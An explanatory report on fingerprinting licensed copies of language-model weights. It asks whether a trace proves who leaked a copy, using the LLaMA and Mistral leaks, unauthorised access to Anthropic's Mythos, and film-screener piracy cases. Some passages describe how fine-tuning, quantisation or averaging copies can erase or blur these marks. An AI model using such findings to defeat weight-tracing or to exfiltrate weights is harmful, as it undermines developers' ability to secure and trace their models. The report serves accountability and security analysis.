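# Leaked model weights traced to a licensee: what the trace proves about who leaked them

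## What does a fingerprint in a licensee's copy identify?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did in August 2026 with a small model called Muse Glimmer, and others keep theirs as private property. Uptime Institute's *Open-weights models fuel appetite for on-premises AI* (2026) describes this divide. A developer can also give copies to a limited number of organisations, called licensees, under contract. It can hide a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each copy before handing it over, so that it can tell whose copy it was if one turns up on a file-sharing site. A good fingerprint can pick one licensee out of thousands, but it is harder to establish whether that licensee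 leaked the copy.

Developers hand out copies partly because some customers aren't allowed to send their data elsewhere. For example, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) is making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside the data centres of organisations with restrictions on processing sensitive information outside. The machines are in the customer's building, but AWS manages the service through which the customer uses the models. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) add a technical reason in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Newer designs use only a fraction of their weights for each word, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion weights, runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Licensees and thieves therefore no longer need a data centre to run a strong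 model.

### How the mark works

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) builds fingerprints from pairs of a secret query and an expected answer. The query reads like an ordinary question, and the answer is sensible but uncommon. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such pair, in which the query asks for the official language of Germany and the expected answer is "Deutsch".

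To choose an answer, the developer ranks all possible next words by the probability the original model gives them, excludes the top words that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The original model gives an answer chosen this way about 1.4% of the time on average. Stranger answers would stand out more, but training a model to give them to normal queries damages it. Training on nonsense queries does less damage, but whoever runs the copy can easily filter those queries out. The developer then fine-tunes the copy on these query-answer pairs, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples.

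Each licensee's copy gets its own selection of query-answer pairs, and the developer keeps a secret register of which pairs went into each licensee's copy. To test a suspect model, the developer runs every query in the register on it. Each time the model gives the expected answer, every licensee whose copy contains that pair gets one point. The developer then traces the model to the licensee with the highest score.

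Take three licensees, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and a register of six pairs.

| Pair | In Alder's copy | In Birch's copy | In Cedar's copy | Leaked file gives the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no |
| Score | 1 | 3 | 1 | |

The register identifies Birch. If someone's changes to the file had erased pair 5, Birch would still lead by two points to one. If they had also erased pair 3, Alder and Birch would tie and the register would identify nobody. The copies deliberately share some pairs. If no two copies shared a pair, two licensees who compared theirs could recognise every secret query, because their copies would disagree on it.

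Real registers use many pairs to widen the margin between the leaked copy's score and the others. Nasery and colleagues give each pair to each copy at random with a fixed probability *p*. With *M* pairs, the leaked copy should score about *Mp* and any other copy about *Mp*² (the paper prints *N*, its symbol for the number of copies, but the score counts pairs). One of their tests used 2,048 copies and a *p* of 0.243. If there were also 2,048 pairs, the leaked copy would score about 498 and any other copy about 121. A model can hold many more pairs than that. The researchers put 24,576 into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

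Liu and colleagues, who call their mark a watermark, work with models divided into many sub-networks, or "experts", with a router that picks a few of them for each word. A secret trigger in the prompt makes the router pick a particular expert, and the choice of expert encodes one digit of a serial number. In the standard version, the number has 16 digits with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion copies. The developer trains 64 small add-ons once, one for each value of each digit, and merges the right 16 into each new copy. Merging took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop processor for the two models they timed. They issued up to 10,000 serial numbers for each of five models and read every copy correctly. With access only to a model's output text, they recovered 234 of 240 serial numbers in full.

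In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the answer to the secret query can itself be the licensee's user ID, so the register does not need to be a separate table of pairs.

### What survives changes to the file

People who run a leaked model often fine-tune it for a task or quantise it first, for reasons unrelated to hiding its source. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Both steps change the weights that carry the fingerprint.

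Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, 77% of the pairs survived when the model had 1,024 of them, and over 60% survived when it had 8,192. In the calculation above, a random loss of 23% would lower the two scores to about 383 and 93, which would still leave no doubt about which licensee's copy it was.

Gloaguen and colleagues got a much worse result from the same method. They marked three chat models with up to 1,024 pairs, fine-tuned each in six ways, and ran detection five times on every result. In 17 of the 18 cases it failed all five times. Quantisation to 8 bits didn't impair detection. At 4 bits they could still detect the mark on one model, but only in one run out of five on the second and never on the third. The two papers differ partly because Nasery and colleagues report the share of pairs that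 survive in a base model, while Gloaguen and colleagues report a yes-or-no verdict on chat models. That hardly seems enough to explain a fall from 77% survival to almost no detection. Gloaguen and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong. For now, survival seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the developer trained the pairs in.

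The newer marks did better in their makers' own tests. Chen and colleagues tried to embed 300 marks in each of 15 models. In each model, 96 to 100% of the marks worked, and at least 94% of the 300 still worked after quantisation to 8 bits. Liu and colleagues could read at least 98% of the digits after fine-tuning, and all of them after two advanced methods of quantisation to 4 bits. But they fine-tuned for only 300 steps of two examples each, and a longer run might do more damage.

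These failures are mostly harmless to a licensee. A damaged fingerprint lowers all the scores together, so the developer tends to get no name and can't trace the leak.

### Marks that show only which model leaked

Many fingerprints are designed to let a developer prove that a suspect model is its own. These ownership fingerprints are the same in every copy, so they can't tell licensees apart. Gloaguen and colleagues propose one in which the model is trained to slightly favour words from a secret list whenever it writes French. The bias is undetectable in a single reply but unmistakable over 1,000, and it survived every alteration they tried. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer, which requires inserting nothing into the model. The pattern of changes differs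 between model families and persists in models derived from the same original.

Either method would show that Birch's leaked file is the developer's model, but it would show the same for Alder's or Cedar's copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing copies of jointly trained models, therefore treats proof of ownership, identification of the recipient and survival under modification as separate capabilities, and notes that tracing a recipient requires an identifier for each copy. A developer could presumably use a different secret word list for each licensee's copy and get per-licensee marks as durable as the French one, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not test that.

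### From the file to the blame

From here on, this report assumes that the match is correct and the leaked file derives from the copy registered to the named licensee. This is a fair assumption when the register is large. Nasery and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms. For 1,024 pairs, the chance that an unrelated model gives more than half of the expected answers is below one in 10²⁴.

Getting from that file to someone to blame still takes answers to six questions:

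1. Which copy is it?
2. Who was meant to hold that copy?
3. Where was it when someone took it?
4. Who took it?
5. Did they mean to?
6. Who is answerable for the loss?

The match answers the first question and the register the second. Neither shows who leaked the file, because the developer adds the fingerprint before delivery and nobody who handles the copy afterwards leaves a trace in that fingerprint. Suppose Birch keeps its copy on servers rented from a host, a company that stores or runs the copy for it. A Birch director might post the file online out of spite, or an engineer might take it home to experiment and leave it in a public folder. An administrator at the host might sell it, or an outsider might download it with a stolen password. In all of these cases the leaked file gives the expected answers to queries 1, 3 and 5, and Birch scores three points. If the file also contains changes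 that Birch made for its own use, they suggest that it leaked after Birch received it, but that is separate evidence, which the developer would have to look for. Unless the developer issued separate marks for different holders within Birch, the fingerprint cannot even distinguish Birch's staff from its host's.

Even the second answer is weaker than it sounds, because a register records whom the developer intended a copy for. Liu and colleagues ask that the mark "reliably identify the intended recipient". If a copy goes missing from the developer's own storage or on the way to the customer, the register will still list it under that customer. *Attestream* (2026), a system for distributing marked datasets, closes part of this gap by having both sides sign a delivery record for each marked copy. With such a record for Birch's weights, the developer could show that Birch had received the copy,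 but not what happened to it afterwards.

Papers on fingerprinting tend to skip the middle of the list. *Attestream*'s survey of earlier work says that marks identify "a guilty recipient", and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) claims to trace a leak to "specific suspicious users". Liu and colleagues say that the owner can trace "the licensee who leaks the model copy". But the adversaries they describe include people who obtained the weights illicitly, for example through a weakness in the supply chain, and in those cases the named licensee is the victim.

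The slip matters most in Liu and colleagues' test of pooled copies, where an adversary averages the weights of several licensees' copies to blur the marks. They allow that the adversary may have obtained the copies through "unauthorized channels", but, following earlier work, they treat identifying one participant as enough to hold everyone involved accountable. If one thief had stolen copies from Alder, Birch and Cedar and averaged them, the trace would list the three victims as colluders. These are engineering papers about whether a mark can be read, and "leaker" is a convenient shorthand for "licensee whose copy leaked", which is harmless unless someone uses it to accuse a licensee.

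*DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from the statistics of their replies, is more careful. It warns that others may overinterpret a fingerprint "as evidence of misconduct", and it calls for corroborating documents or evidence from the weights themselves, a calibrated statement of uncertainty and a way to contest the result. The warning is about mistaking one model for another, but it applies at least as strongly to inferring who leaked a copy from the fingerprint in it. The French developer Mistral blamed a leak of one of its models on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, which no fingerprint could have shown.

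The answer to the sixth question depends on Birch's contract as well as on the answers to the fourth and fifth. If Birch promised to keep the copy safe but left it on an open server, it may owe the developer something even though a stranger took the file. It may owe nothing for the same theft if it did everything it had promised.

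## How have model weights left the hands of licensees?

A copy of the weights can leave a licensee in at least six ways. The table lists them for Birch, the imaginary licensee that keeps its marked copy on a host's servers.

| Route | Who acts | Who at Birch knows at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by the licensee | Birch's managers, or staff on their orders | The managers |
| Employee acting alone | One person who can reach the file | Only that person |
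| Contractor | Someone from an outside firm that Birch let into its systems | Probably nobody |
| Host | An administrator at the host, or the host as a company | Probably nobody |
| Outside intruder | Someone with a stolen password or a way through a software flaw | Nobody, until Birch finds traces |
| Accidental publication | Anyone who puts the file in a public place by mistake | Nobody, including the person who did it |

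The fingerprint would identify Birch in all six cases. Birch as an organisation chose to leak the weights only in the first, and a licensee that did so would have good reason to disguise the leak as one of the other five. The routes are also hard to separate. An intruder may get in with a contractor's password, and an employee who posts the file can claim that someone hacked their account.

The two best publicly documented leaks of model weights are those of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In both cases, the developer had given copies to selected recipients. Public accounts don't name the recipient whose copy leaked.

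### The Mistral leak

On about January 28, 2024, someone with the username "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan that day. People who tried it found that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. They also noticed that the upload listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

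At first, some people suspected Mistral itself, because the company tended to publish models without fanfare and had first released its model Mixtral as a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. (Torrents are a way of sharing large files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another.) Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

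A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained in a post on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. On this account, the copy left by the second route in the table, and the customer's managers may not have known about it. Mensch didn't address whether an employer is legally responsible for such an employee's actions.

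Mistral reacted mildly. Mensch went to the leaked upload's page and proposed a change titled *Might consider attribution* instead of demanding the upload's removal. The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to take the files down.

Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee and did not explain how Mistral had found them. He put the word "watermarked" in brackets, as a description of the copy, and did not claim that the watermark had identified the customer. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports that it did. The post therefore does not establish the first public success of a fingerprint that differs for each licensee. The mark may have been an ownership fingerprint, the same in every copy. Mistral could also have found the customer without any mark. The employee might have confessed, or the customer might have reported the leak. If there were only a few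 early-access customers, Mistral could have asked each of them, though Mensch also wrote that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests a longer list.

A user on the upload's page asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another answered that the version online was a quantised one that Mistral had shared with some partners. The second user gave no source, but the answer fits Mensch's description of the leaked copy as both quantised and watermarked. The leaker may therefore have posted the file more or less as it arrived, without trying to remove the watermark.

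Whatever role the watermark played, Mistral must have had other evidence about the employee and the motive, such as an admission or the customer's logs, but has not published any. Mensch had some interest in this version of events, because it cleared Mistral of leaking its own model for publicity and was gentle on a customer. There is no obvious reason to doubt this account, but it rests on one post by one of the parties.

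### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights for non-commercial research only. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's plan to approve applicants "on a case-by-case basis" from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Within days a 4chan user called "llamanon" had posted a torrent of the smallest and largest versions, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Someone then submitted the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, proposing it as a way for the company to save bandwidth.

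The leaker mistakenly left in the torrent the private download link that Meta had sent them, which should have made tracing easy. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), told The Verge about finding the link while looking through the first files to arrive from the torrent, which would have taken more than 16 hours to download. The link still worked, so Presser used it to download the weights directly from Meta and then published *llama-dl*, a script that let anyone else do the same. Meta shut off the link a couple of hours later. About 90 minutes after that, Presser had put a full copy on rented storage and pointed the script to it, and thousands of people probably downloaded that copy.

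Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker from the link, assuming it had generated a separate link for each approved person and kept a list. This was a reasonable guess about Meta's systems. Analytics India Magazine went further and wrote that Meta had put a unique identifier in the model itself to catch leakers, and that the leaker had left it there. Presser had searched the files and found a link in a script that came with the weights, so the magazine was probably describing the same link. Neither account gives any evidence that Meta had marked the weights.

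The link was more like a delivery record than a fingerprint, but it shows how a trace can go wrong even when it leads to one person. If Meta had put a different fingerprint in the copy behind each link, Presser would have downloaded a copy with the original recipient's fingerprint directly from Meta's server, although Meta never intended it for him. Everyone who downloaded Presser's copy would also have had a file registered to that recipient. Someone who stole the link from the recipient's email before the leak could have obtained and shared the same copy, and the register would have been identical.

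Meta does not appear to have identified the leaker publicly. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which leaves open whether the leaker was a genuine researcher, someone who had won approval under false pretences, or someone using another person's link. Presser doubted that it was a Meta employee, but only because Meta was sending links to outsiders at the time. Meta may well have looked up the link and kept the answer to itself. Its public response was to ask websites to take the model down.

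Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to track the model's distribution, but not who had leaked it. They thought Meta had distributed LLaMA so permissively that it should have known the model would spread. A developer that hands out copies widely with few safeguards may therefore get some of the blame for a leak, however good the trace is.

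Mistral explained how its model leaked but gave no evidence for the explanation. Meta never explained how LLaMA leaked, although anyone could download the evidence.

### Incidents in which the weights stayed put

No leak of weights through the other routes is as well documented publicly, but people have used several of those routes to get other things from AI companies.

In the best-known case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, considered it too dangerous for general release, and let about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use it to improve their security. A handful of people in a private Discord chat also used it that day. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group worked out where the model was from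 information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they guessed the model's web address. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

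Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone copied the weights, although headlines called this a leak of the model. The group could send the model requests and read its replies. Anthropic could in principle end that by revoking the group's access, whereas closing the LLaMA link achieved little because the files were already on other people's machines. There was also no leaked file to check for a fingerprint. The case is still useful for judging a traced leak because it shows that a single break-in can involve several parties. The group combined one contractor's access with information stolen from a different company, which did not require wrongdoing by any of the 40 companies.

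In May 2026 an outside group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of tools for programmers, and said that its core systems were unaffected. The OECD's list of what the group took does not include weights. But such a group would presumably also try to sell weights stolen from a licensee, and if it found no buyer and published them, they would carry the licensee's fingerprint.

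A licensee could publish weights by accident, for example by leaving them in a publicly accessible storage folder. Anthropic made a similar mistake with details of a new model, though not its weights, which it left in a publicly accessible database. It confirmed in March 2026 that it was testing the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). The LLaMA leaker also accidentally included a private link with the files they meant to publish.

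The remaining possibility is that the licensee itself decided to leak the weights. No such decision is publicly known in these cases, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the people who know about such a decision are those who made it, and they would have the most to lose by talking.

### Who holds valuable weights today

The largest holders besides the developers are cloud companies. Anthropic's Claude models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on those companies' machines. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post by Habryka on the online forum LessWrong, started a long argument about how many people can get at the weights there. In the RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, Anthropic at the time promised strong protection against most thieves, including corporate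 espionage teams. It made an exception for "sophisticated" insiders, people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have access to the weights. Habryka estimated that including people at the cloud companies would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. An Anthropic employee did not believe that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access. Jason Clinton, also of Anthropic, wrote that the company applied the same level of protection in the clouds as elsewhere.

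The Anthropic employee and Habryka were partly counting different people. The employee meant those with permission to handle the weights, while Habryka meant everyone who can log in to a machine that holds them, or walk up to it. The employee replied that people without permission would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, even from a machine they could log in to. That is a good reason to suspect them less, but after a leak, an investigator who looked only at people with permission would miss anyone who had found a way around the controls.

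A cloud company could also take the weights on purpose. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think it worth trying this on a competitor within a year. Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, considered the idea absurd because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and getting caught would hurt the company far more than the weights could help it. Hodak's argument seems stronger for now, though Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. A company that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them, so the developer might never have a leaked file to test.

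Other copies are in customers' own buildings, as with AWS's on-premises service. A thief could work for the customer or for AWS, but the fingerprint would identify whichever of the two the developer listed in its register.

Government laboratories also hold copies. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. By August 2025 the o3 model was running there on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, also announced the installation. A model can run on a machine only if its weights are loaded there, so Venado must have held at least a working copy. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine. If a developer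 registered such a copy under the name "Los Alamos", that one entry would cover users from three laboratories as well as the people who maintain the system.

Most of those users could not leak the weights, because typing questions into a model doesn't require read access to the weight file, and a well-run system doesn't give them that access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 or so companies. That is an estimate of how many people could use the model, and it is a poor guide to how many could have copied its weights.

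Counting firms is harder than counting users, because a host may depend on another host. Birch's host might rent its machines from a larger cloud company, which might employ contractors to maintain them. A thief could realistically get in this way. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes how, in October 2026, attackers reached development machines of Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, through its cloud provider. If Birch's copy was stolen this way, Birch might have no contract with the company the thief broke into, and might never have heard of it.

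## What happened when leaked films were traced to named recipients?

Film studios have been tracing leaked copies for more than 20 years. Around awards season they send copies of new films, called screeners, to prize voters and reviewers, often with a different mark in each copy. When a screener turns up on a file-sharing site, the studio reads the mark and looks up who was meant to have that copy, as a developer would look up Birch in its register. The public never learned whose copy of LLaMA or of Mistral's model had leaked, but in several film cases the recipient's name came out. In some cases investigators also found the person who had copied the film.

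The table compares three cases by the same four points.

| | Oscar screeners, 2004 | *The Hateful Eight*, 2015 | *The Revenant* and *The Peanuts Movie*, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the mark pointed to | Carmine Caridi, an actor | Andrew Kosove, a film executive | No recipient is publicly known |
| Who made the leaked copy | Russell Sprague, a friend to whom Caridi sent his tapes | Unknown | William Kyle Morarity, who worked on a studio lot |
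| Evidence beyond the mark | Both men's accounts, shipping labels, tapes and copying equipment in Sprague's house | An office assistant's signature for the delivery | Morarity's guilty plea |
| What happened to the recipient | The Academy expelled him and a court ordered him to pay $300,000, but prosecutors did not charge him | The press named him, and reported no evidence that he was involved | Nothing that is publicly known |

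### Carmine Caridi and Russell Sprague

In September 2003 the seven major studios agreed to stop sending screeners to award voters because they were worried about piracy. Filmmakers protested, and three weeks later the studios agreed to send marked videocassettes, but only to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars. The Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet* puts the number of eligible voters at 5,803. About 80% of them signed a form promising to look after their tapes.

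The marks identified a recipient in their first season. In early January 2004, Sony told the Academy that someone had put *Something's Gotta Give* online. The copy had visible and hidden markings from a tape sent to the character actor Carmine Caridi. Warner Bros. reported leaks of two of its own films to the FBI. Investigators eventually linked seven films to Caridi's tapes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004).

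Seven matches are better evidence than one, because a burglar might pick up a single tape by chance, but whoever took seven must have had regular access to the films Caridi received. That person could still have been a relative, a neighbour or someone stealing his post. Caridi's first response also counted against him. The Academy's executive director, Bruce Davis, said he had spoken briefly by phone to the member under investigation. The member promised to call back with a fuller explanation but never did, and had not yet answered the Academy's follow-up letter.

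Caridi then cooperated with the authorities, and his account led them to Russell Sprague, a friend near Chicago who had copied the films. Caridi had been sending Sprague his screeners for five years, believing that Sprague was a film buff who only wanted to watch them. Every season Sprague sent him FedEx envelopes and labels for the shipments. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested* reported these details from the criminal complaint. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) puts the number at about 60 films a year for at least three years. Agents searched Sprague's house on January 22 and seized copying equipment and hundreds of screeners, many of which he had converted to DVD.

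The FBI could check each part of this story against another. The tapes that Caridi said he had sent were in Sprague's house, and Sprague told the authorities that he had copied Caridi's screeners. This evidence would have made a good case against Sprague even if the studios had not marked the tapes, but the FBI would then have had no particular reason to question Caridi, one of several thousand people with the same films.

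Nobody publicly established who put the films online. Sprague said he had "zero idea" how they had got there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Actor, Friend Sued Over ‘Screener’ Piracy*. He had told the authorities that he made up to six copies of each screener for relatives and friends, and that he also gave copies to an unidentified third person in exchange for free use of a FedEx account. The FBI's Los Angeles office attributed the online releases to "an Internet pirating group", but the Chicago office's announcement a day later, *Homewood Man Arrested for Illegal Duplication and Distribution of Motion Pictures* (2004), summarised the complaint as alleging that Sprague himself had spread the films over the internet. If Sprague was right about the third person, the films went from Caridi to Sprague to that person, and perhaps to others, before anyone uploaded them, and the mark would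 have been the same at every step.

In April 2004 Sprague pleaded guilty to one count of criminal copyright infringement for copying and distributing more than 200 screeners. (The Associated Press later gave the number as 134, in a report quoted by Boing Boing (2005).) He faced up to three years in prison, but died in his jail cell around the end of February 2005, before the court sentenced him.

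Prosecutors never charged Caridi. The Academy's 42-member board voted unanimously to expel him in February 2004, without waiting for the criminal case. Day reports in *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap* that the board expelled him because he had admitted to the FBI that he passed on tapes in breach of his signed agreement. The Academy therefore did not have to infer anything about his conduct from the mark.

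Warner Bros. and Columbia Pictures had also sued both men. Caridi never responded to Warner's suit, and in November 2004 the court ordered him to pay $300,000. According to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004), this was the maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 for each of two films. Columbia's suit was still pending when Sprague died.

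The judgment is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a defendant never responds, the court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, repeats one such allegation, that Caridi and Sprague together sent the digital files to third parties for use on the internet. Caridi had told the FBI that he lent tapes to a friend, and neither account was tested at trial. His seems more plausible, since he had no obvious reason to want the films online, but he also had reason to play down his part.

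Warner also announced that it had found Caridi's screener was one of three sources for pirated discs in more than 21 countries. The other two were camcorder recordings. This affects how much of the damage to blame on Caridi, because a match can show that a recipient's copy was in circulation without showing that it was the only one.

Caridi gave his own account again in 2017. He said he had given screeners to his brother, his sister and other people who couldn't afford to buy films, and told The Hollywood Reporter that "everybody does it". The A.V. Club's *The only person ever ousted from the Academy opens up* reports that he was still getting screeners from the actors' union and lending them to a neighbour. If Caridi lent tapes this widely in 2003, several people besides Sprague could have leaked them, and it took the search of Sprague's house to single him out.

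Caridi's case also falls between the two usual explanations for a traced leak, that the recipient leaked the copy or that a thief took it. He gave Sprague the tapes on purpose, knowing he had promised not to, but there is no good evidence that he meant them to go any further. An engineer at Birch who gave the weights to a friend to experiment with would be in much the same position.

### *The Hateful Eight*

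On December 20, 2015, five days before the American premiere of Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight*, a group called Hive-CM8 released the film online. Two days later, The Hollywood Reporter named Andrew Kosove, joint chief executive of the film production and finance company Alcon Entertainment, as the recipient of the leaked screener. Investigators had used a watermark to trace it to him in less than three days. Fuller and Mazurov reconstruct this timeline in *A Counter-Forensic Audit Trail*.

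An office assistant at Alcon had signed for the disc. Kosove told The Hollywood Reporter, "I've never seen this DVD. It's never touched my hands." He promised that Alcon would cooperate with the FBI and run its own investigation, as quoted in TorrentFreak's *FBI Investigates Hollywood Ties to Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener*. The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by The Escapist, also wrote that FBI agents were going to Alcon's offices that same day to determine who had held the disc, in what order, and when.

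The signature indicates that the disc reached the company. That makes a loss at the duplication plant or with the courier much less likely, though someone could have copied the disc earlier and sent it on. The public record doesn't show what happened after the disc was signed for. It might have lain on a desk or in a post room where colleagues, cleaners or visitors could pick it up, or the assistant might have passed it on to someone Kosove didn't know about. Kosove didn't rule out that someone at Alcon was responsible. He told Deadline, another trade publication, that he was praying it had nothing to do with anyone at the company.

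Kosove resembles an AI licensee more closely than Caridi does, because Kosove's name stood for an office full of people. Birch's name in a developer's register similarly stands for its staff, contractors and host. Caridi received tapes personally, and Warner's complaint gave the approximate date when he signed for *The Last Samurai*.

Hive-CM8 said it had received its copy of the film "from a guy on the street" and apologised for releasing it before it reached cinemas (Chew, 2015, *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino’s New Film*). The group also claimed in its apology that the leak had been good publicity, so it is hard to know how seriously to take any of it. A group that depends on leaked discs has a reason to protect whoever supplies them. Even if the story was true, the man could have been a thief, an employee selling a disc from work, or someone who had bought it from either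 of them.

Hive-CM8's other releases may have held better evidence. The group labelled *The Hateful Eight* as the first of 40 screeners, and TorrentFreak noted that it was unknown whether any of the others were linked to Kosove. If the other films had also carried Kosove's marks, the source would probably have been someone with regular access to Alcon's post, as in Caridi's case. If they had carried many unrelated recipients' marks, a thief at some shared point, such as a courier or a duplication company, would have been more likely than many people leaking at once. An AI developer could make the same comparison. If leaked copies from Alder, Birch and Cedar appeared together, the developer should look first for a host or contractor that all three used.

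The inquiry was still open in the December 2015 coverage, and it isn't clear how it ended. By then, people had shared the film more than a million times. The coverage reported no evidence that Kosove was involved. Business Insider's *The leak of Quentin Tarantino's latest movie has been traced back* called him "likely entirely innocent", which was a fair reading of the evidence, though nobody could point to anyone else at the time.

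### William Kyle Morarity

A few days before *The Hateful Eight* appeared, William Kyle Morarity of Lancaster, California, uploaded two other films, *The Revenant* and *The Peanuts Movie*, to the file-sharing site Pass the Popcorn under the username "clutchit". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Admits Illegally Uploading Screeners of ‘The Revenant’* (2016), he admitted in his plea agreement that he had obtained the screeners without permission while working on a studio lot, copied them onto a portable drive and uploaded them from his home computer on December 17 and 19, 2015.

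More than a million people were able to download *The Revenant* within six weeks. The court sentenced Morarity to eight months of home detention and two years of probation, and ordered him to pay Twentieth Century Fox $1.12 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Sentenced and Ordered to Pay More Than $1 Million* also quotes an FBI official who said Morarity had used a "position of trust" to access the films.

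It is unknown whether a watermark helped the FBI catch him. In its two announcements, the department doesn't mention a watermark, name the person for whom the studio had made the screeners, or explain how the FBI found Morarity. The investigators could have started from his username, his home computer's IP address or a colleague's suspicion. If the screeners were marked, the marks would presumably have led first to the intended recipient, and the FBI would have needed other evidence to identify Morarity.

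This is the clearest film case in which a third party took the copy. Morarity copied the films onto a drive and could leave the discs where they were, so the intended recipient might have noticed little and could honestly have said no if asked whether the screeners were missing.

*The Revenant* was also on Hive-CM8's list of 40 films. The group may have redistributed Morarity's copy, or it may have had a second disc from somewhere else. His guilty plea doesn't settle this because it covers only his own uploads, but comparing the marks in the two files would show whether they came from the same disc.

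### Friends, employees and vendors

In some cases, the person who posted the film was even further from the named recipient. In 2003 Kerry Gonzalez, a 24-year-old insurance underwriter with no connection to the studio, posted an unfinished version of *The Hulk* online. Gonzalez got the copy from a friend at a Manhattan advertising agency that was working on the film's marketing campaign. A judge sentenced Gonzalez to six months of home confinement, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the studio had marked the agency's copy, it would have traced the leak to a company that probably knew nothing about it. The studio would still have had to find the employee who supplied the copy and the friend who posted it.

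Post-production companies, which edit films and add sound and effects, handle copies before award voters do. In 2005 prosecutors charged eight people over *Star Wars: Episode III*, alleging that a man had taken a copy from a post-production facility and shared it with others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Charged with Copyright Infringement for Distributing Latest Star Wars Movie* (2005). The alleged leak resembles one in which an employee of the company hosting a licensee's model weights copies them.

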